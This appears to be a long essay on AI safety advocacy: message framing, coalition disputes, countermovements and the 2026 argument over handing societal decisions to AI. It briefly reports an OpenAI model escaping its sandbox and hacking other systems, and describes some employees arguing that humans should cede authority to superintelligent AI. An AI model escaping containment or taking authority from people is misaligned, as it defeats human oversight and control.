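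This doesn't show that people must hear bad news about AI before they will support rules. Brodeur and colleagues tested praise for AI, but not descriptions of a good future in which rules had made AI trustworthy.

### Visions with the safeguard built in

If a campaigner writes, "AI will help doctors to cure cancer," an opponent can promise the same cure without the regulation. The campaigner could instead write, "Doctors will use AI to cure cancer, and they will always be able to question it, overrule it or switch it off." The opponent could not then drop the safeguard without promising a different future.

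Aguirre's tools and the Pro-Human declaration are visions of this second kind, because human control is part of what makes the future good. In Amodei's essay, safety is mainly a way to reach the benefits, so people who think the danger is small have little reason to care about safety. A vision of human control is therefore a more promising basis for a safety coalition. It may also appeal to people who expect few benefits from AI, such as parents who would be happy if chatbots disappeared from their children's lives.

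But most people believe they already have control. "Humanity must remain in control" is therefore close to what psychologists call a non-loss message, in which the good outcome is that nothing gets taken away. Its popularity in the institute's poll may reflect fear of losing control as much as hope for a better society, so campaigners can't assume this result favours positive vision over threat framing.

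Human control may also cause harm. If an AI system eventually makes better medical decisions than any doctor, patients could die because a doctor overruled it. People who share the goal of curing cancer may then disagree about who should make the final decision.

### Should people ever hand decisions to AI?

This disagreement became public in October 2026, when Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would come to run companies and governments. He said people shared "the intuition that it is inevitable", not a belief that it was good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*). Ball urged listeners to reject that future and published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), presenting it as a personal view.

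*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligent AI to rule over people permanently. The employee did not prefer this outcome, but called it "still much better than what I actually fear most", which was everyone dying. Someone who mainly fears extinction might see rule by a kindly machine as a fairly good result, while someone who mainly cares about self-government would see it as the catastrophe to avoid.

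On 25 November the heads of the companies joined the argument. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, they reasoned that refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people can. They compared this to self-driving cars, which they said people should use more once evidence shows they are safer than human drivers.

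Mills relied on unnamed sources for the views of these employees, but quoted earlier remarks by Amodei. In a February interview, he said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". *Machines of Loving Grace* also describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Amodei also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

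Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that gains in efficiency or security were never worth the loss of legitimacy or self-determination. In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug, which he often supports.

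Rival companies presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

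Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. Others doubted Amodei. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his reply did not address his previous remarks. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argued that it was reasonable to infer that he supported a handover, based on his writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

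Judging by their public statements, the executives disagree less than the quarrel suggests. They all say they want people to keep control of society, and they all sell products that take over more of people's work. Their companies also compete for customers and investors, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only the week before, so each had a commercial reason to appear more trustworthy than the others.

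The harder disagreement is over when AI stops doing tasks and starts governing. A hospital might let AI choose one patient's treatment, then set priorities for its waiting list, then divide the budget between departments. Each step could save lives, and it isn't obvious at which one the AI starts to govern the hospital. People can unite behind "human control" as long as nobody asks them to choose that point. Supporting it also commits them to very little, since the Future of Life Institute uses the phrase to argue for prohibiting superintelligence and OpenAI uses it while trying to build more capable systems.

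The Pro-Human declaration gives a partial answer. It says people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", but AI must not irreversibly limit their control over the future. That seems to let a city use AI to run its traffic lights, as long as the city can take back control. It would probably rule out a permanent handover, even if most voters wanted one.

Supporters could reach that conclusion for different reasons. Wes Moore, Maryland's Democratic governor, told Mills's outlet, Axios, that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Someone who shares that belief might reject even a handover that voters could reverse, while a secular ally might accept one if AI had proved trustworthy and the public had agreed.

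## Can one coalition hold people who fear different things?

Governor Moore and a secular ally can oppose a handover to machines for different reasons and still sign the same letter. The difference matters more once each wants the coalition to spend its time and money on the harm they fear most. Movements have two main ways to accommodate other people's worries, and one tends to cause more trouble.

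### Linking concerns and taking on new ones

Frame bridging links a movement's cause to another group's, as when Berlin's unions linked debt in poor countries to jobs at home. According to *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison reading list on framing, Hank Johnston's 1991 study of Catalonia describes how one master frame united Catholics and Marxists who opposed the Franco dictatorship, as well as people from different classes and ethnic groups.

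In frame extension, a movement takes up issues outside its main interest because it expects potential supporters to care about them. A group founded to prevent extinction would be extending its frame if it hired staff to campaign against chatbots in schools. It would be using frame bridging if it left that campaign to a parents' group and only explained why both groups should want independent testing.

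Benford and Snow cite studies of the peace movement and of a campaign to change Catholic worship in which extending the movement's frame to new issues increased infighting over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. An AI group that takes up electricity bills could face similar disputes. Its founders may ask whether this still counts as AI safety, and an environmental group that has worked on energy for twenty years may resent a newcomer with richer donors.

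Leaders can also lose control of what their movement stands for. Sarah Babb's study of the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886 showed that members could widen a movement's aims themselves, and that this could destabilise the movement if its leaders disliked the new ideas. If a safety group recruits thousands of data-centre opponents, its members might vote to spend the whole budget on zoning.

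### What disarmament activists argued about

In 1993 Robert Benford published a study of disputes within the nuclear disarmament movement in Austin, Texas. He sorted them into disputes over what the problem was, what to do about it, and how to present the cause so that as many people as possible would act. He called the last kind "frame resonance disputes". People can have them even when they agree completely about the danger and the remedy.

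Benford found disputes throughout the movement, and the arguments over whom to blame were often bitter. The disputes affected how the movement organised itself, which groups worked together and how activists saw themselves. Benford concluded that the disputes both harmed and helped the movement. Researchers have reported similar findings about the American labour movement and the campaign against the death penalty.

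The death-penalty campaign suggests that a dispute is likely to help when groups can act independently. Abolitionists and litigators wanted different remedies, but neither needed the other's permission to do their work. People who would never have joined a campaign to change the law could still help to save one prisoner. A dispute probably does more harm when groups have to agree before anyone can act, as the Dutch antiwar coalition found.

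By that reasoning, disputes about presentation should be the easiest to tolerate, since two groups can hand out different leaflets. Disputes about diagnosis are harder, because one group may believe that another's account of the problem helps the people they both oppose, as happened in the AI debate in 2023.

### The quarrel over the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk were among the first to sign. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control of civilisation. It supported its claim that AI could pose profound risks by citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues.

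The paper had warned against exaggerating what language models could do, and its authors objected within days to the letter's use of it to support talk of machines with human-competitive intelligence. They argued that the harms of AI were already happening and came from the people and companies that used it. Their examples included exploited workers, data taken without permission and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted rules that would make companies disclose what their models were trained on and take responsibility for the results.

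Yet the letter also called for ways to label AI-generated material and for liability when AI causes harm, and the people who wrote the paper said they agreed with several of its recommendations. They still would not support it, and more demands could not have changed that, because they thought its diagnosis made the companies' products sound more impressive and drew attention away from what the companies were doing.

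The dispute once divided two groups of AI researchers, and now it also divides American socialists and progressives. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips reports that many people on the left dismiss warnings from Bernie Sanders and AI whistleblowers as "criti-hype", or criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so benefits the industry. Phillips thinks the dangers are real. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) took the sceptical side two days earlier in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*. They suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because the companies were burning through money, and asked why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws.

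The sceptics have a weaker case than in 2023. An OpenAI model has since escaped its sandbox and hacked others, so loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical. Suspicion of the companies' motives is still reasonable.

Some campaigners cooperate without agreeing on what to fear. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups trying to influence AI politics, describes "AI populists" who see the problem as who controls AI, not the technology itself. Someone who thinks chatbots are overrated and someone who thinks they may kill us can both object to a handful of billionaires making the decisions. The *Stochastic Parrots* reply to the pause letter made a similar objection, which now unites some people whom the letter divided.

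### Pausing, licensing, testing and liability

People who agree that AI companies need restraining still have to choose how to do it. Four remedies come up repeatedly, and they take effect at different times.

A pause stops developers from training more powerful models. It offers the most protection if the next model is the dangerous one, but somebody has to define "more powerful" and make sure other countries stop too. The definition can go out of date quickly. In the September 2025 essay *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht points out that a demand to stop at the level of GPT-4 would already have been unworkable.

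Under licensing, a company needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. Officials can refuse, which gives them more power than a tester has. They also decide what a company must prove, and large companies can afford more lawyers to prove it. Opponents of regulation often say such rules protect the companies already in the lead.

Testing produces information. Experts might find that a model helps people make weapons, but their report won't stop anything unless the law specifies what happens to a model that fails. A weak testing law could even help a company advertise its products as safe.

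Liability applies after harm occurs, so lawmakers don't need to predict which ability will turn out to be dangerous. A company that expects to pay for injuries also has a reason to prevent them. This works well for bias and harm to children but badly for extinction, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and nobody would be left to sue.

One law could combine all four by requiring tests, making a licence depend on passing them, holding companies liable for harms the tests miss, and halting development if a model fails badly. The disagreements are mostly about which measure to accept first. People who want a pause may fear that Congress will pass a testing law and move on, as the House of Representatives did after passing its non-binding freeze resolution in 1983. Supporters of testing may fear that talk of a pause will frighten off legislators.

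Another disagreement is harder to settle by combining the two sides' approaches. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a clash between convincing developers to stop advancing their models and keeping the developers considered most responsible in the lead. The second approach needs at least one company to keep advancing its models, so a campaigner can't fully pursue both.

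### Should extinction come first?

The most direct strategy is to say that AI may cause human extinction and ask for a proportionate remedy. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that campaigners who work within the limits of current politics never shift them. It calls for making a pause a serious option, even if governments eventually choose something else. If that worked, mandatory testing might come to look moderate. The essay also warns against reading too much into small protests, since ChatGPT had been available for less than four years. *A political movement will save us from extinction*, by the founder of a group called Sapiens First, argues that superintelligence is very near and politics is not ready for it.

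A group may also last longer if its leaders say plainly what they fear. Members who joined because they fear extinction will still have a reason to come to meetings after Congress passes a law to protect children from chatbots. The leaders will also never have to explain why their leaflets were about a different danger from the one that worried the staff.

But this strategy asks newcomers to accept the least familiar claim first, and extinction did worst in both the American and the British message tests. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, studied protesters themselves, whereas earlier studies had mostly inferred what persuaded them from the organisers' slogans. Protesters were more likely to share the organisers' frames when these dealt with daily life and blamed somebody specific than when they dealt with abstract or distant problems. The study covered only people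 who had already joined a protest, so it doesn't show how to recruit everyone else. It suggests, though, that people who march against extinction risk may be thinking about problems closer to their daily lives.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also objects that the industry will keep lobbying against a safeguard after it passes. A few persuaded legislators may be enough to pass it, but the essay argues that an organised public may be what keeps it in force. Campaigners would then need supporters whom the extinction argument alone has not attracted.

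### A big tent for present harms

The second strategy is to organise around the harms people already worry about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, opens with a protest in San Francisco that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that extinction talk among rich technologists would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. McCoy sees job loss, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of a few unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power.

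John Sherman, who runs a non-profit called GuardRail Now, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that subject. He wants communities to hear about AI from ordinary people who live there instead of from "strangers from a foreign land". A broad coalition therefore changes who speaks as well as what they say. Transformer cites a survey by the Seismic Foundation in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, although few women work in AI safety. An organisation that talks about chatbots and schools might recruit people the field has mostly missed.

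Even a broad coalition needs some rule about who may join. An organiser at PauseAI US says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they accept its proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab argues in the same article that the climate movement holds together because its many groups share one overall goal, to slow and reverse global heating. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and researchers who study superintelligence share no such goal. Rogers thinks they might find one if they met regularly.

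The main objection is dilution, meaning that the largest partners' demands push out the safeguards against catastrophe. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes this argument in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Labour and environmental groups have more members and bigger lobbies than people worried about catastrophe, so they will usually win when the coalition has to choose. For example, a committee might accept two of a coalition's five demands. The union wants help for laid-off workers, the environmental group wants limits on water use, and the safety group wants tests for dangerous abilities. The union and the environmental group can threaten to withdraw thousands of members, while the safety group has much less leverage.

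Transformer sees signs of this already. When Sanders announced a bill on AI, he spoke at length about extinction. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, his likely successor as leader of the populist left, used the word "existential" only for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Transformer asks whether anything about catastrophe will remain once she takes over. One speech doesn't show what she would trade away in a negotiation, but it does show that a partner can support the bill without adopting the safety groups' main reason for it.

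Defenders of broad coalitions reply that the public ranks extinction last among its concerns about AI, so a law may not address it at all without a coalition's support. This is a fair point about a large public campaign, but a weaker one about a small group that could persuade legislators to add one technical clause to a bill. Such a group might do better without partners who want to use the same bill for other purposes.

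Partners also need to agree on some facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of the situation would overwhelm an alliance with wider anti-AI groups. Nguyen gave the water use of data centres as an example. If a safety group believes the figures in a partner's leaflet are wrong, it has to correct the partner in public or keep quiet.

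Hauser (2026) argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* that safety advocates who really believe in catastrophic risk should sacrifice some of their policy preferences to avoid it. Refusing a potential partner's help over a zoning rule is hard to reconcile with warning that the world may end. But a sacrifice is only worth making if the partner gives something back, and Hauser's argument alone doesn't show that labour or environmental groups would.

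### A fight against corporate power

A third approach is to try to avoid dilution by treating all the harms as one fight. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI regulation, began in June 2026 with money from technology workers, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). In *Who we are*, the group describes a "big tent" of union members, parents, safety researchers and progressives. It combines its attack on unaccountable billionaires with a little positive vision, saying that AI can be "genuinely good for people" under the right rules.

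*I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) argues that AI safety is fundamentally a campaign to check corporate power. The pseudonymous writer of this LessWrong post managed Zohran Mamdani's successful general-election campaign for mayor of New York. The post argues that any rule that substantially reduces the risk of extinction, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also reduce the companies' profits, so they will resist it. One law will not be enough, because AI will keep advancing. The writer therefore expects a struggle lasting decades and wants the movement to use the methods of labour and the populist left.

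On this account, campaigns about present harms attract supporters and could also cut the companies' income by winning laws against replacing workers without compensation or against putting chatbots in schools. The adviser adds that such harms weaken society's ability to withstand a disaster.

Even if every effective safety law reduces profits, a law that reduces profits doesn't necessarily make AI safer. A ban on chatbots in schools would cost OpenAI some sales, but OpenAI could go on training more powerful models for everyone else. Such a law would have to improve safety indirectly, by leaving companies with less money or influence to block the next law. That is plausible, but a company that loses school contracts could equally spend more on lobbying to protect its remaining business.

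Naming an opponent helps a coalition because it gives people someone to be angry with and makes room for members who disagree about how powerful AI will become. Gage reports that all five candidates whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election lost. Four were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, however, and the fifth was a Democrat, so the results are weak evidence of how persuasive the message was. They also measure only votes, and people can vote against a candidate without joining a coalition.

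The best objection to this message is that it limits from the start who can join. A conservative who fears superintelligence but admires business may not want to join labour's long fight against corporations. garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, replies that a popular issue need not suffer when partisans take it up. Even the left is not fully united. Jacobin warns against "demonizing" blue-collar workers as class traitors, and construction unions may well want to build the data centres that other coalition members want to stop. The Laborers' International Union left the BlueGreen Alliance over a similar conflict.

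### The case against a mass movement

Leicht would prefer safety groups not to build a popular movement. He argues that researchers don't yet know which rules will matter most, so a useful campaign has to keep changing its demands. Experts can do that quickly, but a mass movement can't, because its members have committed themselves to particular demands and may see a change as betrayal. His example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives around one policy, but they did not stay together for another.

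Road safety campaigners can change course more easily than AI safety campaigners. They can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits, and use the number of deaths to check whether each change helps. No similar count can show whether an AI testing law has prevented extinction. Leicht expects a movement without such a measure to drift towards whatever excites its members, such as a general dislike of technology companies.

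Leicht also worries about authenticity. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht argues that senators voted this way because they saw real opposition, much of it channelled through Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. If safety donors had visibly organised that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have called it fake. Other groups have since faced the kind of attack Leicht predicted. For example, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a plainly hostile article in The Dossier, accuses Humans First of being an effective-altruist project posing as a conservative one.

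His alternative is a set of narrow organisations, each with its own members and subject. He praises Encode, a youth group that has made progress on AI policy partly by supporting laws against child sexual abuse material. Unions could work on jobs and artists on copyright. Opponents would find it harder to blame every safety researcher for one reckless protester. This resembles frame bridging, because each group keeps its own cause and joins the others when a particular bill affects them all.

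Expert influence can disappear with an election. Transformer notes that President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's order on AI, and that the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. McCoy adds that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law, whether or not safety groups are among them.

Leicht was arguing about whether donors should create a movement, but by late 2026 hundreds of local groups were already opposing data centres, most of them without help from people who worry about extinction. Safety groups can still decline to lead them, but they can no longer keep the debate among experts.

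### Are AI companies allies?

These strategies leave open what to do when a company offers to help. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit in the network that backed candidates who favour AI safeguards. The network supported Democrats through one super PAC and Republicans through another. Few unions or parents' groups could have given that much money. A developer's support can also reassure legislators that a rule is workable, since the developer would have to follow it.

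The adviser to Guardrails Alliance rejects the idea that any AI company is "good". Anthropic and OpenAI make money by building systems the adviser considers dangerous, and now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, its investors will expect profits. The adviser calls a bill Anthropic circulated in 2026 "milquetoast". Faiz Shakir, who advises Sanders, has accused traditional safety groups of "coziness" with AI development. PauseAI US draws a similar lesson from climate campaigning, where oil companies misled the public about the effects of their products.

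These critics may be right about incentives, but they can still lose something by refusing all company help. In 2024, Anthropic cautiously supported the amended Californian bill, while OpenAI opposed it. A coalition that treated both as enemies could not have made use of that difference. The risk of taking that help is that a company supports the weakest bill it can accept, and a group that depends on its money then persuades itself that the bill is good enough.

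Money also affects whether people believe the warning. Benford and Snow write that a frame is more credible when the actions of the people promoting it match their words. They cite a study of Operation Rescue, an anti-abortion group that called itself non-violent but used tactics that broke with the traditional principles of non-violence. This inconsistency made it harder for the group to win wider support. A group that says AI may kill everyone while an AI company pays its staff invites the same suspicion that it doesn't mean what it says.

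Coalitions can ally with an industry's employees more easily than with the companies that employ them. Disarmament groups in the 1980s asked former insiders such as Daniel Ellsberg, once a defence analyst, to speak at rallies because listeners would find them credible. AI whistleblowers now have a similar role. Guardrails Alliance takes donations from AI industry employees and the teachers' union while campaigning against candidates the industry supports.

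### Which demands do the groups share?

The disagreements look more manageable when each group asks what a particular law would do for it. The table gives a rough judgement of whom each demand would help if the law worked as its supporters hope. "Partly" means only some versions of the law would help, or the benefit would be small.

| Demand | People who fear extinction | Parents worried about chatbots | Groups fighting bias | Workers who fear losing their jobs | Data-centre opponents |
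|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Off switch | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Liability | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Child protection | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Data-centre moratoria | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Pause on more powerful models | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |

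Testing, incident reporting and liability each help several groups, but how much testing and reporting help each group depends on the details. A test for knowledge of biological weapons doesn't measure how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager, so parents would have to ask for a second test. Adding a test is usually easier than choosing between two bills, so partners can negotiate which tests to include without anyone giving up their main concern. Reporting works similarly, because one law can require companies to disclose both a model's escape from a sandbox and a child's suicide.

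Nearly everyone surveyed supports an off switch, but it mainly protects against a danger that most of the other groups are not organised around, so it may have few defenders when a bill is in trouble. *How Democrats Helped Unleash The AI Tech Bros* (Ali, 2026) criticises California's governor, Gavin Newsom, for vetoing a bill that would have made "kill switches" mandatory.

Data-centre opponents have the least in common with the rest of the coalition. A moratorium on building data centres might slow the training of new models, which partly serves people who fear extinction, but a company can build in another county or country. A moratorium could also delay the replacement of some office workers while depriving construction workers of their next job. An earlier edition of Gage's guide reports that even some populists think it is a mistake to tie AI regulation to the fight over data centres.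 Parents would gain little from a moratorium either, since it wouldn't change the chatbots already on sale.

The table also helps test the claim that pressure over present harms will produce safeguards against catastrophe. Both the big tent and the fight against corporate power depend on this claim. Such pressure could produce those safeguards in several ways.

The most reliable approach is a rule that addresses both groups' fears. If parents win a law that makes companies report serious incidents of every kind, the government will hear about sandbox escapes too. Nobody has to change their mind about extinction for this to work. But the law has to cover sandbox escapes from the start, and child-protection laws generally don't.

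A broad alliance can also stop a law that would hurt all its members. The best example is the Senate's vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium's opponents cared about children, artists and states' rights, and few of them were worried about extinction. But their campaign over present harms helped keep states free to legislate on catastrophic risks too. That September, Governor Newsom signed a California law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents.

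The same alliance may now make a deal harder. In *The flood*, Leicht calls it "almost impossibly broad" and describes advertisements that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran against Representative Lori Trahan over federal rules that would override state laws. The advertisements were about civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. None addressed whether the proposal would make powerful AI safer. Leicht thinks the group is betting that a better federal law will come later. If it doesn't, the group will have given up protections it wanted in order to stand by its allies.

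The most ambitious version of the claim is that people who organise over a present harm will go on to demand more. Gage says that AI populists regard such harms as "organizing gateways" to demands about power and wealth. This may happen. Members of the Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network came to support one another on new issues, but that took years of working together. Legislators can also satisfy a public that wants "AI regulation" by passing a law on deepfakes, and most voters would have no way to tell how little it did about catastrophe. The people who blocked Project Sail or voted for a local moratorium have shown that they will act against a data centre, but few of them have yet had to decide whether to campaign for a testing law.

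## When does warning of catastrophe provoke a backlash?

If opponents of data centres did join a campaign for a testing law, and the law looked likely to pass, AI companies would have a reason to fight the campaign harder. They would resist a costly law however gently its supporters asked for it. That resistance differs from a backlash, which is hostility that a campaign causes through its message, messengers or behaviour, and might have avoided.

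Researchers have studied four ways a warning can provoke a backlash. Opponents may organise against it. People may dislike the proposed remedy so much that they start to doubt the danger. They may distrust whoever gives the warning, particularly if earlier predictions seem to have failed. Or they may associate the cause with violence.

### Opponents who organise

A countermovement is a movement that forms to oppose another. *Countermovements from the Perspective of the Sociology of Social Movements* (Vidomus, 2011) traces sociologists' interest in them to the 1970s and 1980s, when opposition to earlier reform movements intensified.

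David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argued in 1996 that a countermovement is likely when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and that group can find political allies. None of these conditions concerns tone, so a campaign that is close to winning costly rules should meet organised opposition even if it is politely worded, and opponents can safely ignore a campaign that is getting nowhere, however lurid its warnings.

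The AI industry's main campaign network fits this account. Transformer reported that Leading the Future, a group of super PACs whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The Senate had voted a month earlier to leave states free to regulate AI, so the movement for safeguards had just shown signs of success. The industry also had allies in the White House. The timing doesn't prove the vote caused the spending, since an industry with so much money might have entered politics anyway.

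Opponents can also use threat framing. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018), a study of Senate election results, argues that protests signal a movement's side might win. Opposing voters then turn out if countermovement organisations convince them that its victory would harm their interests. A march for a pause on AI could help an industry group warn voters about losing to China.

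The two sides need not resemble each other. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021) compared 26 American gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups between 1945 and 2015 and found significant asymmetries between them. In the AI debate, the industry has far more money than most of its critics, but it would probably struggle to get residents to speak up for a data centre at a council meeting.

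In a 2000 study, the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap examined 224 documents on global warming from 14 conservative American think tanks. They found three main counterclaims: that the evidence was weak, that warming would bring benefits, and that the proposed remedies would do more harm than good. Critics of AI safety make similar arguments: that the danger is science fiction, that AI will cure diseases, and that regulation will hand the lead to China. Showing that the danger is real would answer only the first of these arguments.

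McCright and Dunlap studied what opponents wrote, but not how readers responded. Hopeful messages are not an easy solution, because social scientists who tested positive frames for climate change found that the frames had at best a modest effect on people's concern and support for action.

### When people dislike the remedy

The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay suspected that some people deny a problem because they object to the proposed solution, a tendency they called "solution aversion". They tested this in *Solution Aversion* (2014) with four studies, three on environmental issues and one on crime.

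Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the central experiment, in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the century. Some then read about a regulatory remedy, such as a carbon tax, and others about a free-market remedy, such as innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

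Liberals did much the same on crime. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If about thirty Republicans read each version of the climate text, which is a guess, the true gap could plausibly be from about 10 to 55 points. Comparing two remedies also can't show whether regulation made Republicans more sceptical or green technology made them less so. The experiments measured opinion, so we don't know whether the doubters would have campaigned against a carbon tax.

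The theory still poses a problem for AI campaigners. Research on fear appeals suggests that a warning persuades better when it comes with a remedy that works, but Campbell and Kay's results suggest that this depends on whether the audience can accept the remedy. If people who distrust governments hear that AI could escape human control and that the answer is a worldwide halt enforced by governments, they may find it easier to decide that AI will not escape than to accept the halt. This is consistent with Engagious's focus groups, in which conservatives disliked "more regulation" but accepted specific measures. A direct test would tell all participants about the escape of OpenAI's model from its sandbox, vary only the remedy, and ask how likely they thought another escape was.

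Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published another well-known experiment in 2011, on people who strongly believe that the world is just. Dire messages about climate change made them more sceptical when the problem seemed unsolvable, and less sceptical when it seemed solvable. The wider evidence that frightening messages backfire is weaker, though campaigners often cite this experiment as proof. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, note that psychologists disagree about whether dire and solvable messages interact in this way. Five replication studies in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, with 3,216 participants in total, found only limited evidence that three highly cited strategies persuade people.

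### When people distrust the messenger

Repeated false alarms can make people stop responding to warnings. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that places with more false alarms had more deaths and injuries when a tornado struck, presumably because fewer people took shelter. This evidence is unusually good because it comes from real emergencies.

Predictions of catastrophe are harder to check than tornado warnings, but some come with dates. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed and no apocalypse had occurred. Rode and Fischbeck worried that such failures damage trust in climate science, though we can't tell from a list of predictions whether they did.

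In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. The company released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have cited the episode ever since as an example of AI companies exaggerating their products' dangers. Warnings about extinction are especially open to the charge of exaggeration, because if safeguards prevent the disaster, the warning will look like a false alarm.

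People also notice whether messengers follow their own advice. Shahzeen Attari and colleagues found in 2016 that people were less inclined to take a climate researcher's advice about saving energy if the researcher used a lot of energy at home. An AI executive who warns about the next model while training it has a similar problem.

Attacks on people who warn of catastrophe may mainly reinforce existing doubts. In November 2009, someone published thousands of private emails between climate scientists, and critics accused the scientists of manipulating data. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found that the affair reduced Americans' trust in climate scientists, but mainly among conservatives and strongly individualistic people. If AI follows this pattern, attacks on safety advocates will reduce trust most among the people who are hardest for a broad coalition to recruit.

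### Did Anthropic use fear to shape regulation?

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve a company instead of the public. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

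Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman defended the company, and Amodei rejected the charge while aligning himself with Vice President JD Vance's comments on AI (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

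The charge is effective counterframing because it gives people a reason to dismiss a warning without examining it. People who believe it can treat every new warning as further evidence of the strategy. Some rules would suit large companies, but the California law Governor Newsom had signed two weeks earlier applied to developers of the most powerful models, which few start-ups can afford to train. Sacks also had political reasons to attack state laws, because the administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

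### The attacks of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years helping to train models there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote in a farewell message that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Duncan 2026, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*).

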